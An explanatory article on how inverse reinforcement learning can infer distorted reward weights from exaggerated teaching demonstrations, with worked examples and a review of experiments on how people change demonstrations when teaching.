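# Distorted reward estimates when exaggerated teaching demonstrations are read literally

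## What does a learner assume when it reads a demonstration literally?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or course of action, with higher numbers for better ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes this function and a system learns to behave in ways that earn a high total, but for many tasks nobody can write the function well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving. It may be difficult to specify how a driver should trade one consideration against another, but a learner can watch an expert drive and treat the driving as evidence about the trade-offs. To do this, the learner needs an assumption about why the expert acts as they do, and most IRL methods assume that the expert is just doing the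 task. An expert who knows that a learner is watching may teach instead, and the same algorithm can then infer the wrong reward.

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes *doing*, which is performing a task for its own payoff, from *showing*, which is performing it so that an observer learns about it. The paper gives the example of a cook preparing chicken. For an ordinary dinner, the cook works as efficiently as possible while keeping the raw meat from contaminating other food. In front of a complete novice, the same cook might make sure the novice sees a thorough hand-wash after the raw chicken is handled, to signal that raw meat must not touch the other ingredients. A human novice will probably understand the signal. A machine running a standard IRL algorithm observes that the cook used a lot of soap and a lot of time that could have gone into cooking, and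 it has to estimate from that evidence how much the cook values hand-washing.

### Features, weights and the reward of a path

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from which a learner infers what the demonstrator wants: where the cook stands, what lies on the counter, what the cook does next, and so on to the end of the task. "Path" and "trajectory" are other words for such a sequence. When the demonstrator is showing, the result is a teaching demonstration (many papers write "pedagogic" or "communicative"). A feature is a measurable property of a state or a path, such as the minutes elapsed, the rounds of hand-washing, or the number of times raw chicken touches the salad. A reward weight is the amount that one unit of a feature adds to the reward or takes away from it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the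 common linear form, in which the reward of a path is the sum of weights times feature counts:

R(path) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is the total of one feature along the whole path, and each w is its weight.

Suppose the cook loses 1 point for each minute spent and 10 points for each contact between raw chicken and other food. Washing has no value in itself, so its weight is 0, and one round takes half a minute. Washing once after handling the chicken is worthwhile because it loses half a point and prevents a loss of 10. If one round gets the hands clean, two more would lose another point for no benefit. The cook therefore washes once when alone, but three times with an audience.

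The learner uses the weights to work out a policy, the rule by which it will choose its own actions. It could instead copy the cook's movements without estimating a reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the usual reason to learn the reward function is that it is generally the most compact and transferable description of a task, and a learner that has it can compute a new policy when the environment changes. Errors in the reward transfer as well. Copying three rounds of washing in the same kitchen wastes a minute, but a learner with a mistaken weight on washing will apply it in every kitchen and to every recipe.

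### From behaviour back to weights

To infer weights from behaviour, a learner needs a theory of how weights produce behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls this a "model of behavior", which the algorithm then has to invert. The strictest model requires the demonstrated path to score at least as high as every alternative. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports the standard criticism of early methods that required the demonstrated path to be a clear winner, which is that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and that the list of features always misses something the expert cared about.

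The usual repair is the Boltzmann choice rule. Under it the demonstrator may take any path, but takes better ones with exponentially higher probability:

P(path | w) = exp(β · R(path)) / Σ exp(β · R(path′))

The sum runs over all the paths the demonstrator could have taken. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) points out that in a demonstration this set of alternatives is implicit. The cook isn't given a list of ways to wash their hands, so the learner has to assume which ways were available, and it may be wrong.

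The precision β measures how reliably the learner assumes the demonstrator picks the better option. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses β = 0 for fully random behaviour, with behaviour becoming optimal as β approaches infinity. For the cook, whose triple wash is one point worse than a single one, a precision of 1 gives the single wash a probability of 73% and the triple wash 27% (counting only those two paths). A precision of 3 leaves the triple wash with about 5%. Papers use different symbols for this parameter, and sometimes a smaller value means more reliable choice. Ho and colleagues divide by a parameter λ, so a small λ means reliable choice. They call λ an inverse temperature, although it behaves as a temperature.

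In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) trace the exponential rule to econometrics, where researchers used it for choices among separate options, each with its own utility. They doubt that it suits continuous movements as well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out one derivation, which starts from a person who perceives the value of each option with a random error. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the exponential form. The survey applies the same rule to people who compare two behaviours and pick the better one. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule as the description that assumes the least about someone who on average settles for nearly the best reward. Both derivations model a person who cares about the reward but is imperfect at getting it.

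With a choice rule in hand, the learner can apply Bayes' rule, as Ramachandran and Amir proposed:

P(w | demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration | w) · P(w)

P(w) is the prior, the learner's belief about the weights before it sees any demonstrations. Suppose the kitchen machine starts with two equally likely candidates. In one, washing has its true weight of 0. In the other, each round is worth 1 point for its own sake, so the two extra rounds gain 2 points and lose 1, for a net gain of 1. At a precision of 1, a triple wash has probability 27% under the true weights and 73% under the false ones, so after watching one the machine is 73% confident that the cook likes washing. At a precision of 3, it is 95% confident. Three lessons at a precision of 1 also bring it to 95%, because it treats each triple wash as further independent evidence. A cook who was merely doing the task would usually wash once,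 and those single washes would outweigh an occasional triple wash, but the teaching cook washes three times in every lesson.

Behaviour rarely determines the weights completely. Ziebart and colleagues note that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treat the large set of rewards that fit the behaviour as the key issue of the field. Ramachandran and Amir therefore keep a probability distribution over rewards. They prove that the best policy for a machine acting on that distribution is the one that is optimal for the average reward, so a skewed belief about washing directly affects the machine's behaviour.

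The choice rule contains β and the weights only as a product, so a careful demonstrator with mild preferences can look exactly like a careless one with strong preferences. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the consequence for a closely related rule: a learner that assumes half the demonstrator's true precision recovers the right weights multiplied by two. Ziebart and colleagues leave β out of their formula, so the weights absorb it. A uniform rescaling is often harmless, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal policy. But teaching may not rescale the weights uniformly, as when the cook exaggerates the washing and not the seasoning.

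Many systems skip the full distribution and look for the single set of weights that makes the demonstrations most probable. Ziebart and colleagues show that this amounts to comparing the feature counts in the demonstrations with the counts that the current weights predict, and adjusting the weights until the two agree. If the demonstrations average three rounds of washing, the algorithm looks for weights under which a cook would average three rounds, without modeling what the rounds were for.

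A second version of the Boltzmann rule, used by Ramachandran and Amir and by Ho and colleagues, scores single actions instead of whole paths. The score of an action is its Q-value, the total reward that follows if the demonstrator takes the action now and behaves optimally afterwards. The probability of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions. The two versions can assign different probabilities to the same path. Ziebart and colleagues draw a small road map with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Scoring whole paths gives each route a probability of one third, while scoring actions gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each. When a teaching demonstration includes a loop, the probability of every action in the loop enters the product again on each lap.

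### The literal assumption

A learner reads a demonstration literally when it assumes that the demonstrator chose every action for the reward that the action and its consequences bring within the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call such a system a literal robot, as opposed to a pragmatic one, which expects to be taught. A literal learner can account for clumsiness, haste and inattention with a low β, but not for a cook who knows that the extra washing gains nothing at the sink and does it because somebody is looking. In the example above, the learner's candidate explanations did not include "one round is enough, but there is a novice in the room", so it assigned the probability to other explanations.

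Ramachandran and Amir make two explicit assumptions about the expert that fit teaching poorly. First, they assume that the expert is trying to maximise the total reward of the task, which rules out, for instance, an expert who makes random moves in order to explore. A teacher gives up some of that reward to help the observer understand. Second, they assume a stationary policy, one that does not change with time or with what happened earlier. A teacher's next move may well depend on what the observer has already seen. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, describe demonstrators who revisited and emphasised particular steps in a particular order, a pattern that makes sense only if one tracks the observer's beliefs as well as the demonstrator's position. The path version of the Boltzmann rule has the same limitation. *The Boltzmann Policy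 Distribution* (2022) observes that, under this rule, earlier actions carry no information about the next one once the learner knows the current state, so the learner treats a second pass over the same spot like any other pass.

The 2018 paper gives the example of a parent teaching a child to tie shoes, who may fold the laces so that they clearly resemble bunny ears. A literal learner, which the paper calls a naive observer, assumes the parent is only trying to tie the shoes. It must therefore attribute anything that ordinary performance does not explain either to the reward weights, as a preference for tall symmetrical loops, or to noise. Noise is a poor explanation because the parent is taking special care, and because a teacher's exaggerations lean in one direction, unlike random slips.

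A learner that reads a demonstration literally assumes that the demonstrator aims only at the reward of the task. This assumption dates from the start of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell posed as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Ramachandran and Amir, and then Ziebart and colleagues, relaxed optimality to a graded preference for better actions or better paths, but they kept the assumption about the demonstrator's aim.

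Assuming near-optimal behaviour was sensible for the data these researchers had in mind. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who were trying to reach an address and had no reason to make their route instructive. The team discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. A circular trip in a taxi log is most likely bad data, but circling in a lesson may be what the teacher most wanted the learner to notice. Milli and Dragan make a similar distinction. They consider near-optimal behaviour a fair assumption for a car that learns by observing human drivers, but a doubtful one where the human knows that the robot needs to learn.

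### Exaggeration by an honest teacher

Four kinds of exaggeration matter most for reward inference. A teacher may take a detour to make the goal or the rule easier to recognise, or may loop or repeat a step. A teacher may also keep a wide safety margin, as when a driving instructor gives a cyclist twice the usual room so that the pupil notices the cyclist. Finally, a teacher may visit every acceptable option where one would do, to show that all of them are acceptable. Ho and colleagues' model of showing predicts detours, loops and tours of the safe options in a simple grid world, and they tested for the same behaviour in people. Teachers can also emphasise the bad parts of a task. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) models some teachers as biasing a demonstration towards low-reward states and others towards high-reward ones, and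 a robot that does not know which kind of teacher it has must infer that too.

The cook knows the true reward, does not want to mislead and makes no mistakes at the sink. A demonstrator who is deceptive or misunderstands the task poses a different problem. Here the demonstration is good by a human pupil's standards, and any error the learner makes comes from a mismatch between its model of the demonstrator and how the demonstrator really behaves. This mismatch is called misspecification.

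Reading a demonstration literally can lead to three errors. The first is a false preference, a weight on something the teacher does not care about, like the point per round that the kitchen machine credited to washing. The second is a weight of the wrong size. The learner may correctly infer that the cook wants to keep raw chicken off the salad, but put the penalty for a contact at 30 points, or at 3, when it is really 10. The weight can be too small because a literal learner may also infer too little from a lesson. In Milli and Dragan's example, a teacher who doesn't mind people walking on the grass always walks on it to show this, so a teacher who keeps to the pavement strongly suggests that the grass is off limits. A literal robot expects people who don't mind the grass to use the pavement half the time anyway, so it draws only a weak conclusion. The third error is an odd policy. A robot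 that optimises the distorted reward may do things that neither the teacher nor the pupil would think of, such as washing its grippers three times before slicing bread that has never been near chicken.

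## How do people change a demonstration when they are teaching?

How wrong a literal learner's estimates are depends on how teachers change their demonstrations. Ho and colleagues proposed in 2016 that teachers exaggerate in a predictable way because they choose their actions by considering what an onlooker would conclude from them. A lower precision would account for clumsier actions, but it may not account for predictable exaggeration. The researchers turned their proposal into a model, replaced it with a more general one in 2018, and compared both with how people moved a marker around a grid on a computer screen.

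### The most convincing path

The 2016 model borrows from research on teaching concepts by example. Suppose a teacher wants to convey "even numbers" and may give three examples. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit the concept, and a random draw would produce either with the same probability. But a pupil who sees the first set will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2". A good teacher picks examples that fit the right concept and fit its rivals badly. In a demonstration, the reward function takes the place of the concept and the path takes the place of the example:

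P_show(path | R) = P_obs(R | path)^α / Σ P_obs(R | path′)^α

P_obs(R | path) is the probability that a literal observer, using Bayes' rule, assigns to the true reward R after watching the path. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours paths that convince the observer of R. At α = 0, the teacher picks a path at random. At α = 1, the teacher picks each path with probability proportional to P_obs(R | path). When α is large, the teacher almost always picks the most convincing path.

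Take two possible goals, X and Y, and let X be the true one. Paths A and B lead to X equally well, so somebody who is just doing the task takes each with probability 0.4 (other paths share the remaining 0.2). If Y were the goal, the same person would still end up on path A with probability 0.05 and on path B with probability 0.15, because B passes close to Y. An observer who starts out undecided between the goals then reaches these beliefs in X:

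after path A: 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05) = 0.89

after path B: 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15) = 0.73

A doer has no reason to prefer either path, but a teacher prefers A because it is less probable under the other goal. If we count only these two paths, the teacher takes A 55% of the time at α = 1, 73% at α = 5 and 88% at α = 10. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues prove the general version for a small grid with two goals. If path A is at least as probable as path B when X is the goal, and less probable than B when Y is the goal, a teacher of X will favour A.

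The formula has no term for the points that a teacher loses on a path. Those losses matter only indirectly, through the observer's expectations about doers and through the model's list of possible paths. The list includes only paths that are short enough and that a doer would have at least a small chance of taking under one of the possible rewards. A teacher with a high α will take a path that loses points if it is the most convincing one on the list.

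This model already predicts loops when extra steps carry almost no penalty. The teacher makes a move that points clearly to the goal, comes back by moves that don't point anywhere else in particular, and makes the clear move again. But the loop is only one of the complete paths that somebody had to list in advance, up to a maximum length. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft of the paper by Ho and colleagues complained that they could not follow how the model produced the loops. The 2018 model makes it much easier to see how they arise.

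### Planning around the observer's belief

At each step in the 2018 model, the teacher earns the task's ordinary reward plus a bonus for any increase in the observer's belief in the truth.

R_show = R_task + κ · (b_after − b_before)

Here b is the probability that a literal observer assigns to the true reward function, before and after seeing the step. The weight κ is the number of points that the teacher would give up to raise b from 0 to 1. When κ = 0, the teacher is an ordinary doer. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) uses the same model but writes the weight as β, which here stands for the precision.

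Without discounting, the belief bonuses over a whole demonstration add up to κ times the difference between the observer's final and initial beliefs. A teacher therefore can't gain by confusing the observer and then correcting the confusion. But the teacher can give up some task reward to leave the observer better informed, a tradeoff the 2016 formula could not express.

Loops occur because the teacher's best move depends on the observer's current belief as well as the teacher's position. That belief has changed by the time the teacher returns to a tile, so the best move there may be to go round again on the second visit and to leave on the third.

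For illustration, suppose a teacher wants to convey that orange tiles are safe, and a doer who knows this is twice as likely to make a lap on and off an orange tile as one who knows they are dangerous. An undecided observer's probability that orange is safe rises from 0.50 to 0.67 after one lap, then to 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94 after the next three. With κ = 10, the four laps earn the teacher about 1.7, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.5 points. If each lap also takes away 1 point, the teacher makes two laps and heads for the goal. If it takes away slightly less than half a point, the teacher makes four. If it takes away nothing, the teacher has some reason to continue as long as the observer has any doubt.

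These figures are close to the settings Ho and colleagues used in their simulations. They set the weight at 10 and discounted rewards by 5% per step, so a 10-point goal reached two steps later is worth about 1 point less.

The 2018 model has two further advantages over the older one. It doesn't require anyone to list the paths in advance, which matters because some participants in the experiments wandered for more than 25 steps. It also covers environments where the same action can have different results, so a teacher can't choose a complete path beforehand and be sure of following it.

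### Showing people where the reward is

For their first experiment in 2016, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded one because of missing data. The grid had three possible goals, marked %, # and &. In an opening block, participants had to find the reward without being told where it was. The experimenters then assigned each participant to be a "doer" or a "shower". Doers read "The reward is at location X", with one of the symbols in place of X, and earned a bonus based on how many correct goals they reached. Showers read "Show your partner that the reward is at location X". Their bonus depended on how well a randomly matched partner, who did not know where the reward was, did after seeing their moves.

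A participant who wants to reach & can go up and then right, or right and then up, but starting to the right looks like a walk to # for longer. The 2016 model therefore predicts that showers will go up first and enter & from the left and, for similar reasons, that they will enter % from above. Each participant had three trials with each of these goals. Showers made the disambiguating entry on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3 (about 61%), compared with 1.05 (about 35%) for doers (p < .001). Teaching clearly shifted the choice of path, but showers still took the more ambiguous route on nearly four trials in ten.

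The researchers point out that the lesson was also largely redundant. Anyone who sees the marker stop at & knows where the goal is, whichever side the marker came from. People still made the path itself informative.

The model predicted no difference between the conditions for the # goal, but showers "swerved" more often than doers, changing direction more than once on the way (on an average of 0.83 trials, against 0.26 for doers; p = 0.03). Ho and colleagues suggest that showers wanted to look as if they were heading straight for the goal, which means zigzagging on a grid without diagonal moves. The researchers noticed the pattern in plots of the paths and tested it afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. If the result holds up, teachers deliberately do some things that are not informative in this model's sense.

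### Coloured tiles

The second experiment of 2016 is closer to reward learning because the demonstrators had to convey the values of features. Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people and analysed data from 58, with 29 in each condition. The grid contained white tiles worth 0 points, a yellow goal worth 10, and orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each of these last three colours was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions.

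Everybody first trained in eight pairs of rounds. In the first round of each pair, they explored the grid to learn which colours lost points, and in the second they applied this to a new layout without feedback. Doers then learned which colours were safe and played for 2 cents a point. Showers received the same information and also won points for playing, but the experimenters told them that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid. That person's points would be added to the shower's bonus. According to the fuller description in Ho and colleagues, each shower also knew that the partner could not see the points the shower won or lost. For payment, the researchers credited each shower with the highest score a partner could have earned.

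The design depends on the partner using a different grid. If the partner only had to repeat the same walk, the best demonstration would be an efficient walk that the partner could copy step by step. A teacher who knows the layout will change has to convey what the colours mean.

Doers took efficient routes. If orange and cyan were both safe, they crossed whichever was on the way. Showers tended to visit both, to stay on coloured tiles when a white one was available, and to go back and forth where two safe colours met. Ho and colleagues measured each habit:

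- Showers returned to places they had already visited 1.38 times on average, and doers 0.10 times.
- The variety of coloured tiles, measured as the entropy of the visits (a number that is higher when visits spread evenly over more colours), was 0.50 for showers and 0.39 for doers.
- Once they had stepped on a first coloured tile, showers spent 87% of their visits on coloured tiles and doers 82%.

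All three differences were statistically significant, but their sizes varied widely. Doers hardly ever returned to a tile, so the loops were almost exclusive to teaching. But doers spent nearly as much of their time on coloured tiles as showers did.

The researchers found no difference in the number of points the two groups earned (p = 0.80). That follows from the rules of the task. Safe tiles are worth 0 and steps lose no points, so a teacher could circle over safe tiles indefinitely and lose only time. A reviewer of the draft by Ho and colleagues had objected to calling such paths suboptimal, because they collect the same return as the short ones. Unlike the cook, who gives up a point by washing three times to help the novice, the teachers in this experiment lost no points by taking detours. The results show that people add informative detours when they lose no points by doing so, but leave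 open how many they would add if each detour lost them points.

### Is it just noise?

Another reviewer raised the possibility that people might instead behave more randomly when they try to teach, in which case any model with more randomness would fit them better. This matters for a literal learner because noise is one of the two explanations available to it.

The published paper fits both models to both groups. To fit the doers, the doing model needed a noise level λ of 0.02 for seven of the eight reward functions and 0.04 for the eighth. To fit the showers, it needed a λ between 0.08 and 0.30 for four of the functions. So a literal reading makes teachers look more careless, at least for some rewards. But even when λ could be raised, the doing model described the showers less well than the 2016 teaching model did.

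The 2018 model allows a cleaner test because it contains the doing model as a special case. A likelihood-ratio test can therefore show whether the teaching terms improve the fit by more than extra parameters would by chance. Ho and colleagues ran this test on the 2016 data separately for each of the eight reward functions. It rejected the doing model for seven of them when people were showing, and for one when they were doing. With eight tests at the 5% level, at least one false rejection would occur about a third of the time, so the single rejection among the doers is weak evidence against the doing model.

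The 2020 reanalysis examined the same 58 people individually. Ho and colleagues could reject the doing model for the people who were showing the task (p < 10⁻³⁹) but not for those who were only doing it (p = .15). On average, adding the teaching terms improved the model about four times as much for people who were showing as for people who were doing. When the researchers shuffled people between the two groups 10,000 times, no shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one. This is good evidence that the extra movement is not random, but it doesn't show that people use anything like the model's computation. Ho and colleagues present the model as a description of the problem people are solving, not of the method they use.

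The fitted weights separate showers from doers less clearly than the tests do. The average weight on the observer's belief, κ, was 5.31 for showers, which would mean giving up about 5 points to turn a completely mistaken observer into a completely correct one. For doers it was 2.55, although they had no observer to inform. The test found no significant benefit from the extra parameters for doers, so the model is probably using them to fit some of the quirks in doers' behavior. A single person's fitted κ would therefore be weak evidence of whether that person was teaching.

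In both models, the teacher plans for a literal observer. The 2020 fits estimate how noisy the teacher expects this observer to think a doer is. For showers, this imagined noise (a temperature, so higher is noisier) averaged 1.64, while the noise in the showers' own choices was 0.22 and in the doers' choices 0.15. Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that people teach as though the pupil expects much noisier choices than people actually make. Such a pupil learns little from any single step, which would give the teacher a reason to repeat it.

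The imagined observer in the model is also limited to the eight reward functions of the experiment, in which a coloured tile is worth either 0 or −2. It therefore can't conclude that orange is worth collecting, however often the teacher circles on orange tiles. Teachers who plan for such an observer have no reason to worry about giving that impression. How well a real algorithm learns from these demonstrations depends partly on whether it resembles the observer they were made for.

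### Teaching at a price

Ho and colleagues also ran an experiment in which extra moves did carry a penalty. The lesson was about how part of the world works, not about what is valuable. They compare it to teaching someone to use a can opener, where exaggerating the squeeze and the turn makes the mechanism clear but may not be the most efficient way to open the can.

Participants started at the bottom of a grid and had to reach a yellow goal worth 50 points. They lost 1 point for every step and 10 for every red tile. Green tiles were "jumpers", which could carry the player over the next tile. A strong jumper moved the player two tiles three-quarters of the time and one tile otherwise, while a weak jumper moved the player two tiles only a quarter of the time. The jumpers in a round were either all strong or all weak.

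The researchers recruited 80 people and trained them on 16 grids in which they had to work out how strong the jumpers were. They then split the participants into 39 doers and 41 showers. Both groups knew the jumpers' strength in each of the 16 test rounds. Showers also knew that a partner would watch them and judge whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and that the partner's answer would win or lose them 50 points.

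The simplest way to teach a partner whether the jumper is strong or weak is to jump a lot in safe places, so that the partner can count how often it works. Another way is to jump over a red tile. With a strong jumper, the player lands on the red tile a quarter of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 points. With a weak one, the average loss is 7.5. Suppose that walking around the red tile takes four extra steps. A doer then jumps if the jumper is strong and walks if it is weak, so the attempt shows what the player believes, even if the player lands on red. If the way around takes only one extra step, a doer will usually walk in either case. A teacher with a strong jumper may still jump, since a player who knew the jumper was weak would be much less likely to try. Jumping then loses 1.5 points more than walking on average. A correct answer from the partner wins 50 points and a wrong one loses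 50, so the jump makes up for that loss if it raises the chance of a correct answer by 1.5 percentage points.

To separate the two ways of teaching, Ho and colleagues simulated one teacher who plans for an observer that reasons about intentions, and another who plans for an observer that only tracks outcomes. Both teachers jump more than a doer does, but only the first takes risky jumps more often than a doer, because a risky jump is a useful signal only to an observer who asks why the player took the risk.

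People behaved like the first. Showers made about 0.7 more jumps per round than doers, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high (both p < .0001). In this task, teachers risked losing points to inform an observer. However, the partner's answer was worth as much as the goal, and the experiment didn't vary that reward, so we can't tell from this experiment how quickly the exaggeration would shrink if the reward for teaching were smaller.

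The model comparison was less clear than it had been for the coloured tiles. The doing model failed for both showers and doers, who had nobody to teach, but it failed far more badly for showers (an average test statistic of about 32 per person, against about 4.5 for doers). The teaching model also leaves a good deal of the showers' behaviour unexplained. Its best fit treats about 18% of a shower's actions as random choices, compared with 3% for a doer. For the coloured tiles, the figures were 5% and 4%. Some of that 18% may be teaching of a kind that the model leaves out, and some may come from people planning imperfectly, since it is hard to plan a lesson on a grid full of hazards. A learner that expects teaching would be unable to explain the same part of the showers' behaviour.

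### Exaggeration towards infants

Developmental psychologists described exaggerated demonstrations well before anyone fitted these models. In *Evidence for ‘motionese’*, Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn (2002) asked 51 mothers to demonstrate the properties of five novel objects, either to their own infant (aged 6–8 or 11–13 months) or to an adult partner. With infants, the mothers made larger movements, repeated themselves more, kept the actions simpler, came closer, and were more enthusiastic and interactive. The word "motionese" is modelled on "motherese", the sing-song speech that adults use with babies. The review *InCHORRRuS* reports that signers also make their signs simpler, slower, more exaggerated and more repetitive for infants.

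The motionese study compared demonstrations for infants with demonstrations for adults, and its results suggest that people exaggerate more when they think the pupil knows less. The study didn't involve robots, but people might plausibly exaggerate for a robot too if they see it as a very inexperienced pupil.

Parents exaggerate some things more than others. *Repetition in infant-directed action depends on the goal structure of the object* (2009) reports on 39 mothers who demonstrated six objects. The mothers were more likely to repeat the whole series of actions for the three objects that required a particular order to reach a conspicuous goal. van Schaik, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Motion tracking of parents’ infant‐ versus adult‐directed actions*, recorded the movements optically instead of relying on human raters, and found that some changes were general and others were specific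 to the action. Meyer, van Schaik and colleagues (2022), in *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants’ attention, learning, and exploration*, report that larger movement is one of the action-specific changes. A learning system that corrected for teaching by shrinking every gesture by the same factor would therefore get some of them wrong.

Meyer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which mothers showed their infants how to nest cups. The mothers varied their movements more after the infant did something irrelevant with the cups, and less after the infant got it right. This is roughly what the 2018 model predicts, since the demonstration changes with what the pupil seems to have understood. The Mechanical Turk teachers had no such feedback and had to guess what their partner was thinking.

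Infants constantly look away, so parents also have reason to exaggerate to hold their attention. Neither model includes this reason, because both assume an observer who always watches. Meyer and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 23 infants, about 15 months old, as they watched an animated figure stack rings or cups with normal, large or varying movements. A brain rhythm that the researchers treat as a sign of attention was strongest for the varying movements, and consistently large ones did not have the same effect. Some of the exaggeration in a recorded lesson may therefore have served to keep the pupil watching and carry no information about the task.

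## How does a detour made for teaching become a false preference?

Teachers visit places that people who are just doing the task would skip. Maximum-entropy IRL, introduced by Ziebart and colleagues, computes reward weights from visit counts, so we can calculate the weight that one detour produces.

### Observed count minus predicted count

The algorithm begins with a guess at the weights. It works out how a demonstrator with those weights would behave under the Boltzmann choice rule, and how much of each feature that behaviour would produce on average. Then it changes every weight by the same formula and starts again:

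new w = old w + η · (observed count − predicted count)

The observed count is the average amount of the feature in the demonstrations, and the predicted count is the average amount under the current weights. The step size η is a small positive number that sets how far the weights move in each round.

Ziebart and colleagues derive the difference in brackets as the gradient of the demonstrations' log-probability, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises that probability fastest. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the loop out as an algorithm for a later version of the method, which is equivalent to the original when each action has only one possible result. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the log-probability is concave in the weights, so it has no lower peaks where the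 search could get stuck. Any error in the final weights therefore comes from the model or the data, not from where the search started. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the same gradient.

If the demonstrations contain more of a feature than the current weights predict, the weight on that feature rises. The higher weight makes visits to the feature more attractive, which raises the predicted count, and the weight settles when the predicted and observed counts match. A visit the teacher made to inform somebody raises the observed count by the same amount as one the teacher enjoyed.

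### Three blue tiles

In a constructed example, a demonstrator can reach a goal by a direct path of 4 steps or by a detour of 8 steps that crosses 3 blue tiles. Each step loses 1 point, and blue tiles have a true value of 0. The literal learner knows the step penalty, assumes a precision β of 1, and must estimate the weight w on blue.

Under the learner's model, the direct path has a reward of −4 and the detour has a reward of 3w − 8. The Boltzmann rule makes the odds of the detour depend only on the difference:

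P(detour) / P(direct) = exp(3w − 4)

With the true weight of 0, the odds of taking the detour are exp(−4), so a doer takes it 1.8% of the time and averages 0.05 blue tiles per trip. A learner that watched a great many such trips would correctly estimate w at 0.

Now a teacher wants to show that blue is safe and takes the detour in 8 of 10 demonstrations. The average rises to 2.4 blue tiles. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.5, the algorithm goes through these rounds:

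| Weight on blue | Predicted share of detours | Predicted blue tiles | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.05 | 2.35 |
| 1.17 | 38% | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 1.80 | 80% | 2.41 | −0.01 |

To find the end point directly, set the predicted odds equal to the observed odds of 8 to 2:

3w − 4 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so w ≈ 1.80

The learner has assigned the three blue tiles about 5.4 points in total, or 1.8 each. Four of those points cancel the penalty for the four extra steps. The other 1.4 account for the demonstrator choosing the detour by four to one, since a tie would have produced an even split. A blue tile is now worth more than the point lost by stepping onto it, so a system trained on this reward has an incentive to seek out blue tiles.

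Applying the Boltzmann rule to single actions gives the same result here, because the demonstrator makes only one choice, where the two paths split.

More lessons of the same kind don't help. A thousand demonstrations with 800 detours also give 1.80, and the standard error of the estimate falls from about 0.26 to about 0.03, so the learner becomes much surer of a wrong number. The teacher doesn't need to exaggerate very often, either. One detour in ten demonstrations gives a weight of 0.60, and five in ten give 1.33, because even one in ten is far more than the 1.8% that the learner expects from somebody who is indifferent to blue. (A learner that also estimates the precision could put some of the detours down to noise.)

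Matching the demonstrations' feature counts does not rule out a false preference. Ziebart and colleagues take from Abbeel and Ng a guarantee that a learner who matches these counts performs as well as the demonstrations did, whatever the demonstrator's true weights. The guarantee covers performance, not the weights, and it uses the demonstrations as the standard. These demonstrations average 7.2 steps, where a doer would average 4.1, so a learner that reproduces them on the same grid scores about three points worse than a doer would.

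### When the teacher always takes the detour

Suppose a more thorough teacher takes the detour in all ten demonstrations. The observed count is now exactly 3 blue tiles. The predicted count gets closer to 3 as w rises but never reaches it, because the model always gives the direct path some probability. The predicted share of detours is 99.3% at w = 3 and 99.998% at w = 5. Each increase in w makes the demonstrations slightly more probable, so no finite estimate of w fits best. The same thing happens after a single demonstration that takes the detour, and a teacher may give only one.

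A prior keeps the estimate finite by making very large weights improbable. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimisation method with a similar effect, because it favours weights with small absolute values. With a bell-shaped prior centred on 0, ten detours out of ten give a weight of about 2.2 if the standard deviation is 1 and about 3.6 if it is 10. The same lesson therefore produces quite different rewards depending on a setting the designer may have chosen for convenience. For eight detours out of ten, the narrower prior lowers the estimate only from 1.8 to 1.7.

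The result also depends on which other paths the learner considers. Suppose the teacher could have made an extra lap, for a total of 12 steps and 6 blue tiles. Somebody who loved blue would have made that lap, so skipping it is evidence against a very high weight on blue. When the learner also considers this third path, ten detours out of ten give a finite estimate of 1.33, even without a prior, and eight out of ten give 1.23 instead of 1.80. The learner still infers a false preference, but a smaller one. The runaway estimate occurs when no path the learner considers contains more blue than the one the teacher took. In their taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues saved computation by comparing each trip only with a fixed class of reasonably good paths, and they note that this limits the consideration of cycles. Applying the same restriction to teaching demonstrations would tend to exclude the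 laps that a lover of blue would have made.

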